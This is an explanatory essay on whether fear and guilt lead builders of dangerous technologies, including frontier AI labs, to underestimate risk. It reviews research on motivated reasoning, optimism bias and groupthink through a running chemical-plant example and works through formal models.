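# Self-reassurance and optimism bias among the builders of a risky technology

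## What does it mean to say that builders reassure themselves?

Self-reassurance means adopting or keeping a belief partly because it calms one's fear or guilt. People who design, test or run a dangerous technology have an obvious motive for it, since they work close to the danger and would share the blame for an accident. If self-reassurance lowers their estimates of risk, the people who know a technology best may be poor judges of its safety. Psychologists and economists have studied the tendency in people generally for decades, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently applied the idea to companies that build AI systems.

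An imaginary engineer at a chemical plant must approve a relief valve, which lets gas out before a tank bursts. For weeks she has been afraid that the valve sticks. It opens on the test bench, but the pressure trace shows a lag that could come from a slow valve or a slow sensor. She decides that the sensor was slow, records a pass and sleeps properly for the first time that month. The plant starts up on Monday without a second test.

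The claim that she reassures herself has four steps, each leading to the next. She feels fear, or guilt if she is thinking of the operators. The feeling biases which evidence she looks for, or how she interprets the evidence she has. Her estimate of the chance of failure is then lower than the trace warrants. Because of that estimate, somebody makes a riskier decision, in this case to start up without a retest.

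Any step in this causal chain can fail. Fear leads many engineers to order more tests. A generous reading of one trace will hardly change an estimate that is based on ten thousand earlier valves, and a plant manager with a deadline might have started up on Monday whatever the engineer wrote. A claim that self-reassurance changed a decision therefore needs evidence that fear produced the optimism and that the decision would otherwise have been different. Evidence that the builders were frightened or optimistic isn't enough.

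### How the terms differ

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants, whatever their reason for wanting it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished wanting to reach a particular conclusion from wanting to be accurate. She argued that people can't simply believe what they like, so they search memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion, build a case they think would persuade a neutral observer, and don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know. An engineer who wants to pass a valve remembers the three sensors that lagged last year but not the two valves that stuck. She also needs a justification that looks reasonable to her, so she would have had to fail the valve if it had stayed shut on the bench. The bias can therefore have the most effect where the evidence is ambiguous, and a new technology produces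 a lot of ambiguous evidence.

Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly because one wants it to be true. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, use the term more narrowly, for self-deception that makes a person feel better about the future. They distinguish this from self-deception that protects a person's moral self-image, pride in their abilities or power to persuade others. The engineer could have all of these motives at once, since she dreads an explosion, would hate to be someone who endangers operators, takes pride in the valve she designed and has to convince a customer that it works. Self-reassurance covers the dread and the guilt, but not the pride or the need to persuade. An engineer who feels no fear and hopes the valve works only because she has a holiday booked may be thinking wishfully, but she is not reassuring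 herself.

Fear and guilt can be separate motives for self-reassurance. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Islam in which people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the COVID-19 pandemic distorted their beliefs about the risk to others rather than the risk to themselves. This suggests a social motive more than worry about their own health.

Optimism bias, by contrast, is a systematic tendency to judge bad outcomes less likely, or good ones more likely, than the evidence warrants. The term describes a pattern of errors without specifying the cause, so the engineer's estimate for one valve can't reveal it. If she had put the chance of failure at 1 in 100 for each of 500 valves, she should have expected about five to fail. Twenty failures would be a sign of optimism bias, but wouldn't show why she underestimated the risk.

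*The Trouble With Overconfidence*, by Moore and Healy, distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. A person can overestimate her own performance, wrongly rank herself above others, or be too sure that her beliefs are accurate. The engineer might think that she reads nine traces in ten correctly when she reads only seven correctly, or that she reads them better than equally good colleagues. Or she might give a range for the failure rate that is far too narrow. This last fault is very common. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time. Excessive certainty can be pessimistic as well as optimistic, since an engineer can also be much too sure that the valve will fail.

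The planning fallacy concerns time and cost. People commit it when they are confident that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. When asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case estimate. Our engineer commits the fallacy if she knows that approvals at her plant overrun by weeks and still expects this one by Friday. She may do so without being afraid. Buehler and colleagues attribute the error mainly to people thinking through their current plan instead of considering how their past projects went, but add that people are probably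 most ready to dismiss that record when they dislike what it implies.

### Other reasons for a low estimate

Suppose an investigator establishes that the engineer's estimate was too low. Several explanations compete with self-reassurance, and each would leave different traces.

A builder who gives a reassuring estimate may never have believed it. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly break rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Famous cases support the model, such as that of the Ford executives whose documents compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with a price for the lives the redesign would save. But there is little evidence for it as a general account. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies that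 found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

What people do when their own lives or savings are at stake can help separate this explanation from the others. An engineer who thinks a valve is bad will stay away from it. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) ran a test of this sort on mid-level managers in securitization, the business of bundling mortgages into tradable securities. It used public records to compare the managers' own home purchases with those of stock analysts and lawyers who had no special knowledge of housing. Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold, or at least stopped buying. Instead, the managers in the study bought second homes and traded up during 2004–2006, and their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups.

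That is good evidence against the picture of a cynical industry that knew about the bubble. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had hedged with other investments, and they allow that someone who processed all the available information rationally might also have missed the bubble. The second caveat matters more here, because a personal stake is evidence of whether a belief is sincere but very little evidence of where it came from. Money could have produced the belief by giving people a reason to want it. Distinguishing belief driven by pay from belief driven by fear would require comparing people on the same pay who face different amounts of danger.

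Honest error needs no motive of any kind. In Moore and Healy's model a person begins with an expectation m, receives a noisy signal y and, following the ordinary rules of probability, settles on

αm + (1 − α)y,

where the weight α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the noise in the signal. They wrote this for quiz scores, but the arithmetic carries over to hazards. Say that engineers expect 2 failures per thousand valves from past experience, that a new design truly fails 20 times per thousand, and that the tests are noisy enough to make α one half. The average honest estimate is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, about half the truth. Swap the numbers, so that engineers expect 20 and the true rate is 2, and they arrive at 11 again, this time far too gloomy. A technology that is more dangerous than its predecessors will mislead people who want nothing except the right answer.

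Self-reassurance should only lower people's estimates of a risk, and should lower them more when the failure is more dreadful, so errors in both directions point to honest mistakes. Moore and Healy list several rare dangers that people overestimate, including injury in a terrorist attack and death within the coming year, which counts against the view that dread generally makes people optimistic.

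A related bias comes from the wish for consistency. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) gave entrepreneurs information about an invented business venture, piece by piece. After an introduction, they used only pieces they had written and pretested to favor neither accepting nor rejecting the venture. The entrepreneurs read each piece as support for the option they already leaned towards, including when that option was rejection. This made them more confident, which in turn biased their reading of the next piece. Earlier researchers had measured this distortion at an average of 15.2% for physicians and 15.5% for auditors, where 100% is the greatest possible distortion.

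An engineer with this bias passes the valve because she was already inclined to pass it. If she had started the week inclined to fail it, she would have taken the same lag as evidence that the valve was slow, and that conclusion would not have reassured her. The test for this bias is therefore whether reversing her starting inclination would reverse her conclusion. Asking her whether she was biased helps little, since Boyle and colleagues report that people's own sense of whether they were biased consistently fails to track how biased they were.

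Vaughan herself prefers routine to calculation as an explanation. Much of what passes for decision-making in organizations is rule-following, and labor is so divided that each person's step can look legitimate when the combined result is not. She also coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it so far. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she went to the archives on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster expecting to find calculating managers and found this process instead. At the chemical plant, routine would mean that this is the fifteenth lagging trace, that the fourteen earlier valves all held, and that the engineer ticks a box marked "sensor lag" without feeling anything. Acceptance should then grow with each valve that holds,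 among calm and anxious staff alike, and the box should startle a newcomer from another plant. Self-reassurance, by contrast, could operate on the very first trace.

Then there is selection: perhaps nobody's judgment changed, and the optimists are simply the ones who build. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked this out for people who all want the common good. Each of N people estimates the value of a project, whose true value is V, with a random error that averages zero, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If V is negative, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

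P = 1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. For a harmful project with V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single person goes ahead wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people the chance that somebody does is about half, and with five it is 58%. No one in the model is selfish or biased, yet whoever ends up building has overestimated the project.

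The same thing happens within a single person. Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, found that people overestimate the option they are going to choose even before they choose it, so the overestimate cannot come from a desire to justify the choice afterwards. In one of their experiments, which the Tuck School of Business describes in *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, people saw listing sheets from recent home sales, picked the house they thought had sold for the most, and then overestimated its price. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, derived a similar result for fully rational agents who start from different beliefs. His agents also credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside factors, which in an accident inquiry would look very much like people protecting themselves.

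Selection and self-reassurance differ in when people become optimistic. People who reassure themselves should become more optimistic after they commit to the work, whereas selection brings in people who were already optimistic. Researchers could check for selection by asking applicants for their views, including those who turn the job down. Comparing a workforce's average view over the years can't distinguish the two explanations, because the average also becomes more optimistic when worried people resign.

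The clearest evidence for self-reassurance would come from changing how much people have to fear while keeping their pay, information and choices the same. Engelmann and colleagues did this in a laboratory with the threat of mild electric shocks. Nobody can do this with workers at a chemical plant, so judgments about real builders rely on imperfect comparisons.

### From valves to AI developers

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Its staff have to judge whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, whether it might act against its developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would hold. The lab relies on those judgments when deciding whether to train, release or hold back a model. Much of the evidence is ambiguous, like the lagging trace. When a model behaves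 well in a test, it may be safe, or the test may have missed something.

One of the tests above is much weaker for AI researchers. The engineer can avoid the danger by staying home on Monday, but a researcher who fears a catastrophe for all of humanity gains no safety by resigning. If such researchers keep working, that is weak evidence that they believe the work is safe, because they may think that others would build the technology anyway.

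The AI researcher Andrew Critch made an early attempt to identify the biases that would impair developers' judgment, in a list he wrote for the 2018 draft of a research agenda on AI and human survival. He chose effects that had held up when many psychology findings were failing to replicate. A prospective coauthor asked him to remove the list, arguing that academic AI researchers would not know the psychology, and later left the project. Critch published the passage only after a May 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI had made the subject more respectable. He thought developers might fail to notice that a system had become impossible to stop, or might notice but wrongly believe that it was on humanity's side.

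Most of the list has nothing to do with fear. The illusion of control is an inflated expectation of personal success. Scope insensitivity is the failure to grasp orders of magnitude intuitively, and Critch noted that it could make people overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it. The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to grow fond of what one sees often, so developers might come to trust a system because they have spent months with it. Escalation of commitment, or the sunk cost fallacy, keeps teams on a failing course. Guilt might contribute to this escalation if stopping would mean admitting that years of work had been dangerous, but Critch did not give this as the reason.

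Optimism bias comes closest to fear, because it concerns harm to oneself. Critch pointed out that an AI system able to kill everyone would kill its developers too. They might therefore judge their own system safer than other people's, or accept that it could hurt somebody but assume that it would never hurt them. The research he cited is mostly about how people compare themselves with their peers, such as thinking they are less likely to get cancer or crash a car. Moore and Healy explain how such results could arise even if people had no wish to feel safe. People know less about others than about themselves, so they pull their guesses about others further towards the middle, which makes a rare misfortune seem less likely for themselves than for others. The comparison with peers also fits extinction badly, because everyone would suffer the same fate.

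Critch's list gives reasons to expect misjudgment at AI labs, but it does not include motivated reasoning, of which self-reassurance is one form. He granted that exaggerating a technology's risks also does harm, but doubted that exaggeration was holding AI back, since AI researchers were well funded and generally optimistic about their work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among others, have accused the labs far more bluntly of underestimating the danger.

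## Does fear of an outcome make people judge it less likely?

The charge that AI developers calm themselves with low estimates of danger assumes that people in general tend to judge an outcome less likely when they dread it. Engelmann and colleagues found that most people tend to do this when the evidence is hard to interpret and they can do nothing about the danger. But other researchers have found that frightening people raises their estimates of risk.

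### Shocks, losses and striped patterns

In the first of five experiments, sixty people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether the stripes leaned left or right. One direction was dangerous, which meant that a shock to the wrist followed one time in three, within eight seconds. No shock followed the other direction. Participants knew in advance which direction was dangerous, and the experimenters switched it between blocks of trials. Each participant had set the strength of the shock beforehand, at a level they rated 7 to 9 on a pain scale of 0 to 10. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and accurate answers could earn money, so they did best by reporting the pattern as accurately as possible.

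Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. Someone who hopes a pattern is safe will miss some of the dangerous ones and do slightly better on the safe ones, because there the answer she hopes for is correct. In the later experiments, which they ran online, the threat was a loss of money.

| Experiment | People | What they judged | Threat | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
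|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one striped patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one striped patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority color among 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | Tilt of one striped patch | Losing 50p, or failing to gain 50p | 14 for losses, −5 for gains |

Over the first four experiments, people averaged 78.1% correct on safe patterns and 69.8% on dangerous ones. Guessing would have given 50%, so the threat reduced their advantage over guessing by almost a third.

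Clumsiness caused by fear does not seem to explain the gap. It should have made the gap widest on the easy patterns, where people could tell that they had seen a dangerous one, but the gap was widest on the hard patterns. People should also have done better overall when the experimenters removed the threat, but average accuracy rose by 2.7 points in the second experiment and hardly at all in the fourth. Superstition, a feeling that answering "safe" might keep the shock away, also seems unlikely to explain much of the gap. Of the people asked afterwards, 81% knew that their answers had made no difference to the shocks, and the gap among them was 8.3 points, against 9.7 among the rest.

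In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest, and only the 8-point gap was statistically significant. The gap was also wider for harder patterns in the next three experiments, as one would expect from Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to strike a kind of bargain. In their model a person shades her belief to get relief from dread, and pays for it with the money she loses by being wrong and the mental effort of fooling herself. Economists count the relief as a gain in anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread a person feels now from thinking about what will happen later. The best bargain gives a gap of

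W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ),

where Z is how bad the outcome is, q is its chance after a dangerous pattern, σ is how prone the person is to dread, M is the prize for accuracy and λ is how hard the evidence makes it to fool oneself. A worse outcome should widen the gap and a bigger prize should narrow it.

The effects of loss size and prize size did not follow the formula. When the loss rose from 10p to £5, people reported more anxiety (4.15 on a five-point scale, up from 3.39), but the gap grew by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. When the prize rose from 10p to £8, the gap stayed at about 17 points. People did notice the bigger prize, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but the flash lasted only 150 milliseconds, which is too short for extra effort to help much.

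The dots were different because people had up to 40 seconds and could count them. Those who said they sometimes counted showed a smaller gap when the prize was £10 instead of 5p. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and had no significant gap left, whereas those who never counted were right 73% of the time and the bigger prize didn't reduce their gap. So paying for accuracy helped when it led people to collect better evidence. Engelmann and colleagues revised their model so that people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence. On that account, a bonus for the right verdict would do little to improve the judgment of the engineer with her single lagging trace, unless it made her run the second test.

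The fifth experiment comes closest to showing how much of this bias is due to fear. Half of the 600 people started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one kind of pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the opposite kind appeared, so everyone could expect to end with £8. Those facing losses showed a gap of 14 points. Those hoping for gains showed a small gap in the other direction, which looks like pessimism but may have been hedging, since a person who correctly answers "no gain" at least has a chance of the accuracy bonus. A simple wish for more money should have biased both groups towards the good news, but only the group facing losses showed that bias. Earlier laboratory studies had looked mostly at gains, which may be why their results were so mixed.

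The evidence that anxiety itself causes wishful thinking is weaker. People who reported more anxiety showed more wishful thinking, but the link was only marginally significant until Engelmann and colleagues excluded participants who had struggled with the instructions. A loss fifty times larger made people more anxious but barely changed their wishful thinking, which is hard to explain if anxiety is the cause. The safest reading is that the threat of a loss causes wishful thinking, probably through anxiety, but that more anxiety does not reliably cause more of it.

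Not everyone judges a feared outcome less likely. In their 2019 working paper on the shock experiment, Engelmann and colleagues reported that about 63% of people leaned towards the comforting answer, while the rest showed no bias or leaned towards the frightening one. Only 8 of the 60 participants had a bias that was statistically significant on their own data. The differences between people are fairly stable, though. In the online experiments, people's scores on one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their scores on the other half.

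The gap was smallest in the experiment with physical pain. The recruitment message mentioned shocks, so the people who dread them most may not have signed up, which could explain the smaller gap. Similarly, people who most fear a chemical accident may not apply to work at a chemical plant.

### The older evidence for optimism

Long before these experiments, most psychologists believed that people are optimistic about their own futures. In the classic study, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, the students rated themselves as more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as lung cancer. Since a whole group can't be below its own average, this looked like proof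 of bias.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, showed that people with no bias at all can produce the same result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain will get. Imagine 100 people who know their own fate. They answer on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6 who will get cancer circle +3. The other 94 are a little safer than average and circle −1. The mean is

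(6 × 3 + 94 × −1) / 100 = −0.76,

and a researcher would record a group of optimists, although every one of them answered correctly. For the answers to cancel out, the unlucky six would have to circle a number close to 16.

This arithmetic also implies that people should look pessimistic about rare good events, since most of them will correctly say that they are unlikely to win. Someone who expects good fortune in general would be hopeful about those events too. The experiments in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* did not find such general optimism. People were too hopeful about rare bad events and common good ones, and too gloomy about common bad events and rare good ones. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, a review of three decades of work, concludes that the criticisms apply mainly to studies that compare a group with its own average. They do not apply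 to Buehler's finding that students missed their own deadlines.

Sharot's belief-updating task measures optimism by comparing how far people revise their estimates of risk after good and bad news. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, told them the average rate for people like them, and later asked again. To illustrate the result, they describe someone who puts her risk of cancer at 40%, learns that the average is 30%, and lowers her estimate to 31%. Someone who starts at 10% and learns the same average raises the estimate only to 14%. Fifteen of the 19 people revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. For each additional percentage point of error in their first estimate, they revised by about 0.72 points when the news was good and 0.33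 when it was bad. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so they had taken in the bad news but given it less weight.

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this too is an artifact. Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people like her will be robbed, but her building has a guard, which halves her odds, so she puts her own chance at 25%. Then she learns the true average is 30%. With her odds still halved, she correctly lowers her own chance to about 18%. But the original task counts the 30% as bad news because it is higher than her first answer of 25%, so she appears to have reacted to a warning by becoming more confident.

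Even when trials are sorted correctly, unbiased people can revise their estimates more after good news than after bad. Suppose her neighbor, who has the same guard, had thought the average was 20%. He started at 11% and should also end at about 18%. Both were wrong about the average by ten points, yet she should revise by 7.4 points after good news and he should revise by 6.5 after bad news. If living in that building had doubled their odds, the bad news would have led to the larger revision. Shah and colleagues compared people's revisions with what the rules of probability require, and found no evidence of optimism in five experiments. They added that every available method of checking, including theirs, has important weaknesses.

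In reply, Garrett and Sharot (*Optimistic update bias holds firm*, 2017) sorted trials by what people believed about the average, as the critics wanted, and the bias remained. They also worked out how far people thought their own circumstances changed their odds. The mean factor was 1.12, statistically indistinguishable from 1. At 1, people's circumstances make no difference to their perceived odds, and the artifact disappears. Shah and colleagues had assumed a mean of 0.70 in their simulations. Garrett and Sharot also offered an explanation for the critics' odd finding that people update pessimistically about good events. Most events on the critics' list were uncommon, which leaves more room to revise estimates downwards than upwards, and random numbers produce the same pattern. With a balanced list of everyday events, people updated optimistically about both good and bad events.

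The debate has since moved to neutral events, which people neither want nor fear. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported asymmetric updating even for these events, a pattern that no motive could explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent and found no asymmetry. They had not preregistered the study and were defending their own theory, and their reanalysis of Burton's data is less conclusive than their title suggests. In the pooled data from 500 people, one of four supplementary analyses showed the asymmetry and the other three narrowly missed significance. They had also said in 2017 that the original method misclassifies only a small number of trials, but in the new study it would have misclassified a quarter of the trials about neutral events.

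The best replication comes from a more neutral group that included Punit Shah, the lead author of the 2016 critique. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, found that healthy people revised their beliefs about bad events more after good news than after bad news, while people with depression revised about equally after both. So the pattern replicates for bad events, but researchers still dispute whether it reflects a wish. That dispute hardly matters for the question of fear, because these studies did not vary how frightened people were. They could establish an optimism bias without showing that anybody was reassuring themselves.

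### When fear raises the estimate

Some experiments suggest that people judge an outcome more likely when it is dreadful. Harris and colleagues asked 389 Americans to imagine a container dropped at random onto an area crossed by underground watercourses. Some read that it held poison and would kill thousands if it hit the water supply. Others read that it would make the water taste very slightly different. Both groups had the same map and the same true probability, but in this scenario and another about dice, people gave higher estimates when the outcome was bad. Whether the victim would be the participant or someone else made no significant difference.

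Imaginary poison may not frighten anyone. People may also overestimate the risk on purpose, because underestimating the risk of poison is worse, and engineers add safety margins for the same reason. Harris and colleagues tried a game with a real £5 at stake, and people again judged the loss likelier than a neutral outcome. But many players hadn't believed that the money was theirs to keep, and Harris and colleagues do not report the effect for the repeat that fixed this problem. Their result and Engelmann's are hard to fully reconcile. In the shock experiment, people's stated confidence shifted by about as much as their answers did, which counts against the explanation that hope affects what people see but not the odds they state.

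In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more chances. They argued that fear makes events seem uncertain and out of one's control, while anger brings a sense of certainty and control. Much of this work concerns a fearful temperament, or a fear that people carry over from something unrelated. Judging a plane crash less likely does nothing to relieve a fear of spiders, so there is no reason to expect self-reassurance in such a case.

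*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, which Lerner published with three colleagues in 2003, is more directly relevant because people judged the likelihood of the same thing they feared. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the researchers prompted some of 973 Americans to dwell on their fear of terrorism and others on their anger. The fearful group thought further attacks were more likely than the angry group did, and planned more precautions.

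Threat can also remove the bias toward good news in Sharot's task. Garrett, Sharot and three colleagues reported in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018) that people who felt threatened in the laboratory took in bad news about as well as good, and that firefighters on duty took in bad news better when they were more anxious. Karnick (2022), in *Assessing the effect of negative mood states on valence-dependent belief updating*, found that putting people in a sad mood also reduced the bias. Of the people studied in this literature, the firefighters are the most like the engineer at her plant, and their anxiety seems to have made them better at taking in warnings.

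Some people habitually expect the worst, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. It serves to soften disappointment or to turn worry into preparation. Engelmann and colleagues measured it with statements such as "I spend lots of time imagining what could go wrong", which arguably also describes a good safety engineer's job. People who agreed with the statements tended to show less wishful thinking, but the link was clear only among those who had found the instructions easy.

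*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the experiments on the broader question of whether wanting an outcome changes what people expect. When people had to name the outcome they thought would happen, they too often named the one they wanted, but the review found no such effect when they stated a probability or their confidence. Builders may therefore answer "Will it be safe?" more wishfully than "What is the chance of an accident?" Engelmann's result on confidence is again an exception, and it is the one that involved real dread.

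### Whether people can do anything about it

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), by the communication researcher Kim Witte, proposes that frightened people deny a danger when they feel helpless and prepare for it when they don't, which would explain much of this. A fear appeal is a message meant to scare people into protecting themselves, such as a warning about smoking. In Witte's model, a person first judges how serious the danger is and how exposed she is to it. If it seems trivial, she stops thinking about it. If it frightens her, she then judges whether an effective remedy exists and whether she could carry it out. If she believes both, she tries to control the danger. Otherwise she tries to control her fear by avoiding the subject, attacking the message or resorting to denial, which here means ignoring, explaining away or forgetting bad news she has received.

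Engelmann's volunteers could do nothing about the shock, and most leaned towards the comforting answer. Firefighters have equipment and training, and Americans in 2001 could at least make plans. This pattern fits Witte's model well, but the studies weren't designed to test it, and they differ in many other ways. The poisoned water supply doesn't fit, because people could do nothing to stop the container and still gave higher estimates. A direct test, which Engelmann and colleagues suggest as a next step, would be to give some volunteers a way to pay to avoid the shock and measure whether their wishful thinking shrinks.

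The evidence comes from decades of research on health campaigns. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen found that strong warnings changed behavior most when they came with a remedy people felt able to use, and provoked the most defensive reactions without one. In *Threatening Communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok applied stricter criteria, including only the six experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately and measured what people did. Raising the threat changed behavior only when people had an effective remedy, and then by about 0.31 standard deviations.

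The largest review is evidence against the part of Witte's model that matters most here, that frightened people retreat into denial when they feel helpless. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people and found that frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do, as Witte would expect. But the review found no circumstances in which fear backfired, and his model would lead us to expect some.

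That doesn't refute the claim about beliefs, because the review did not measure how likely people thought the harm was. A smoker can resolve to quit and still think that cancer happens to others. There is fairly good evidence that a workable remedy makes frightened people more likely to act, but much weaker evidence that helplessness lowers their estimate of the danger. Engelmann's experiments don't allow a comparison with people who could act, because every participant was helpless.

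### From volunteers to experts

An expert on a new technology may have to judge a harm that is years away and has never happened. The finding about ambiguity applies best here, because there is no past failure rate to check a hopeful guess against. The finding about incentives probably applies too, since rewarding experts for being right can't do much if they have no way to learn more.

The speed of the task is a bigger obstacle. Volunteers had between a fraction of a second and 40 seconds to look at a pattern, while experts spend months on an assessment, write down their reasons and hear objections. Engelmann and colleagues say in their working paper that the shock experiment captures an instantaneous kind of self-deception, and that money may matter more in slower reasoning. Slow reasoning could correct a hopeful first impression, but it could also give a clever person time to build a case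 for it.

Dread may also fade with distance. A shock eight seconds away is easy to fear, but a catastrophe ten years away may cause very little anxiety on an ordinary working day, leaving little for a comforting belief to relieve. Climate change is the closest parallel tested with the updating task, because it is slow and affects everyone. In the first study of *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 43.1% of people gave more weight to good news and 48.2% gave more weight to bad news, with no significant difference overall. This gives little support to the idea that people are optimistic about distant, shared dangers, although there is far more data on climate change than on a technology nobody has built before.

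Expertise alone does not protect people from optimism bias. Sharot, Korn and Dolan cite research showing that financial analysts expect improbably high profits and that divorce lawyers underestimate the damage divorce does. But neither group has much to fear from the outcomes it misjudges, so their optimism is a poor example of self-reassurance.

Builders differ from the volunteers most in how much control they have. An engineer can order a retest, redesign the valve or refuse to sign. If Witte is right, fear should make her more careful, and denial should be more common among people who are just as frightened but think nothing they do will make a difference. That could include a junior tester whose reports go unread, or a director convinced a competitor will build the technology anyway. Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing staff who have the authority to stop a project with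 staff who don't, provided both groups face the same danger and see the same test results. Unlike Engelmann, they could not score anyone's accuracy, because nobody knows the right answer for a harm that has never happened.

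## How can denial spread through a group that shares the danger?

Engelmann's volunteers judged their striped patterns alone, but people who build dangerous technology mostly work in teams, where a colleague's mistake can hurt them as badly as their own. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) modeled a team whose members would all like to ignore the same warning. He concluded that when colleagues' denial puts a person in more danger, it also gives her a stronger reason to deny the danger herself.

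### Facing a warning or denying it

Suppose the engineer with the lagging valve joins a team of ten designing a new plant. All ten see the same test report, which contains either good or bad news. Each then decides whether to continue her part of the work or stop. Later the plant opens, and the result affects all ten.

Bénabou writes each person's eventual payoff as

θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)e₋ᵢ].

Here eᵢ is 1 if she presses ahead and 0 if she stops, and e₋ᵢ is the average of her colleagues' choices. The weight α is the share of her outcome that depends on her own work, and the remaining 1 − α depends on theirs. The value of pressing ahead is θ, which equals θH after good news and a lower number, θL, after bad news. If θL is negative, anyone who keeps working after bad news does harm.

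People in the model also get anticipatory utility while they work, in proportion to the payoff they expect, and s measures how strongly they feel it. When the news is bad, this tempts the engineer to explain the report away, so that she can keep working and stay hopeful until the plant opens. If she accepts the report, she stops work and dreads whatever her colleagues may do. Her ability to fool herself is limited, because if she knows that she tends to forget bad news, she will put less trust in the good news she remembers.

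Her net incentive to deny bad news is what she gains from denial minus what she gains from facing the facts:

−m − δ[c − (δ + s)αθL] + δsr[(1 − α)λθL + θH − θL].

The burden of suppressing the news is m, which might be stress or the trouble of avoiding certain people. The burden of the work itself is c, δ is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one, and λ is the share of her colleagues who face bad news. Her confidence that the good news she remembers was real is r. It is 1 if she always faces bad news and falls to q if she always denies it, where q is the chance of good news before anyone has seen the report. The part in the first square brackets is her loss from working on something she should have stopped. The last part is her emotional gain from believing that the report was good. She denies the bad news if the total is positive.

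### Two outcomes from the same facts

Let α = 0.2, δ = 1, q = 0.8, θH = 10, θL = −8, c = 0.8, m = 0.1 and s = 0.22. With these values, the project will probably go well but will do a lot of damage if it goes badly, and each engineer depends mostly on the other nine.

If her colleagues all face bad news (λ = 1) and so does she (r = 1), her incentive to switch to denial is

−0.1 − 2.752 + 0.22 × (−6.4 + 18) = −0.30.

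It is negative, so she goes on facing the facts. If they all deny bad news (λ = 0) and so does she (r = 0.8), it is

−0.1 − 2.752 + 0.22 × 0.8 × 18 = +0.32,

and she goes on denying.

The difference comes entirely from how much relief denial offers. In both groups, denial lowers an engineer's payoff by 2.5: 0.1 for suppressing the news, 0.8 for the wasted work and 1.6 for the damage her own work does to her. Among realists, everyone stops after bad news, so an engineer who accepts the news expects a payoff of 0. Denial would let her expect 10, and multiplying that gain by s gives relief worth 2.2, which is less than the loss of 2.5. Among deniers, an engineer who accepts the news knows that nine others are continuing harmful work, and she expects −6.4. Denial lets her expect +6.4 instead, so the relief is worth 2.8, which is more than the loss.

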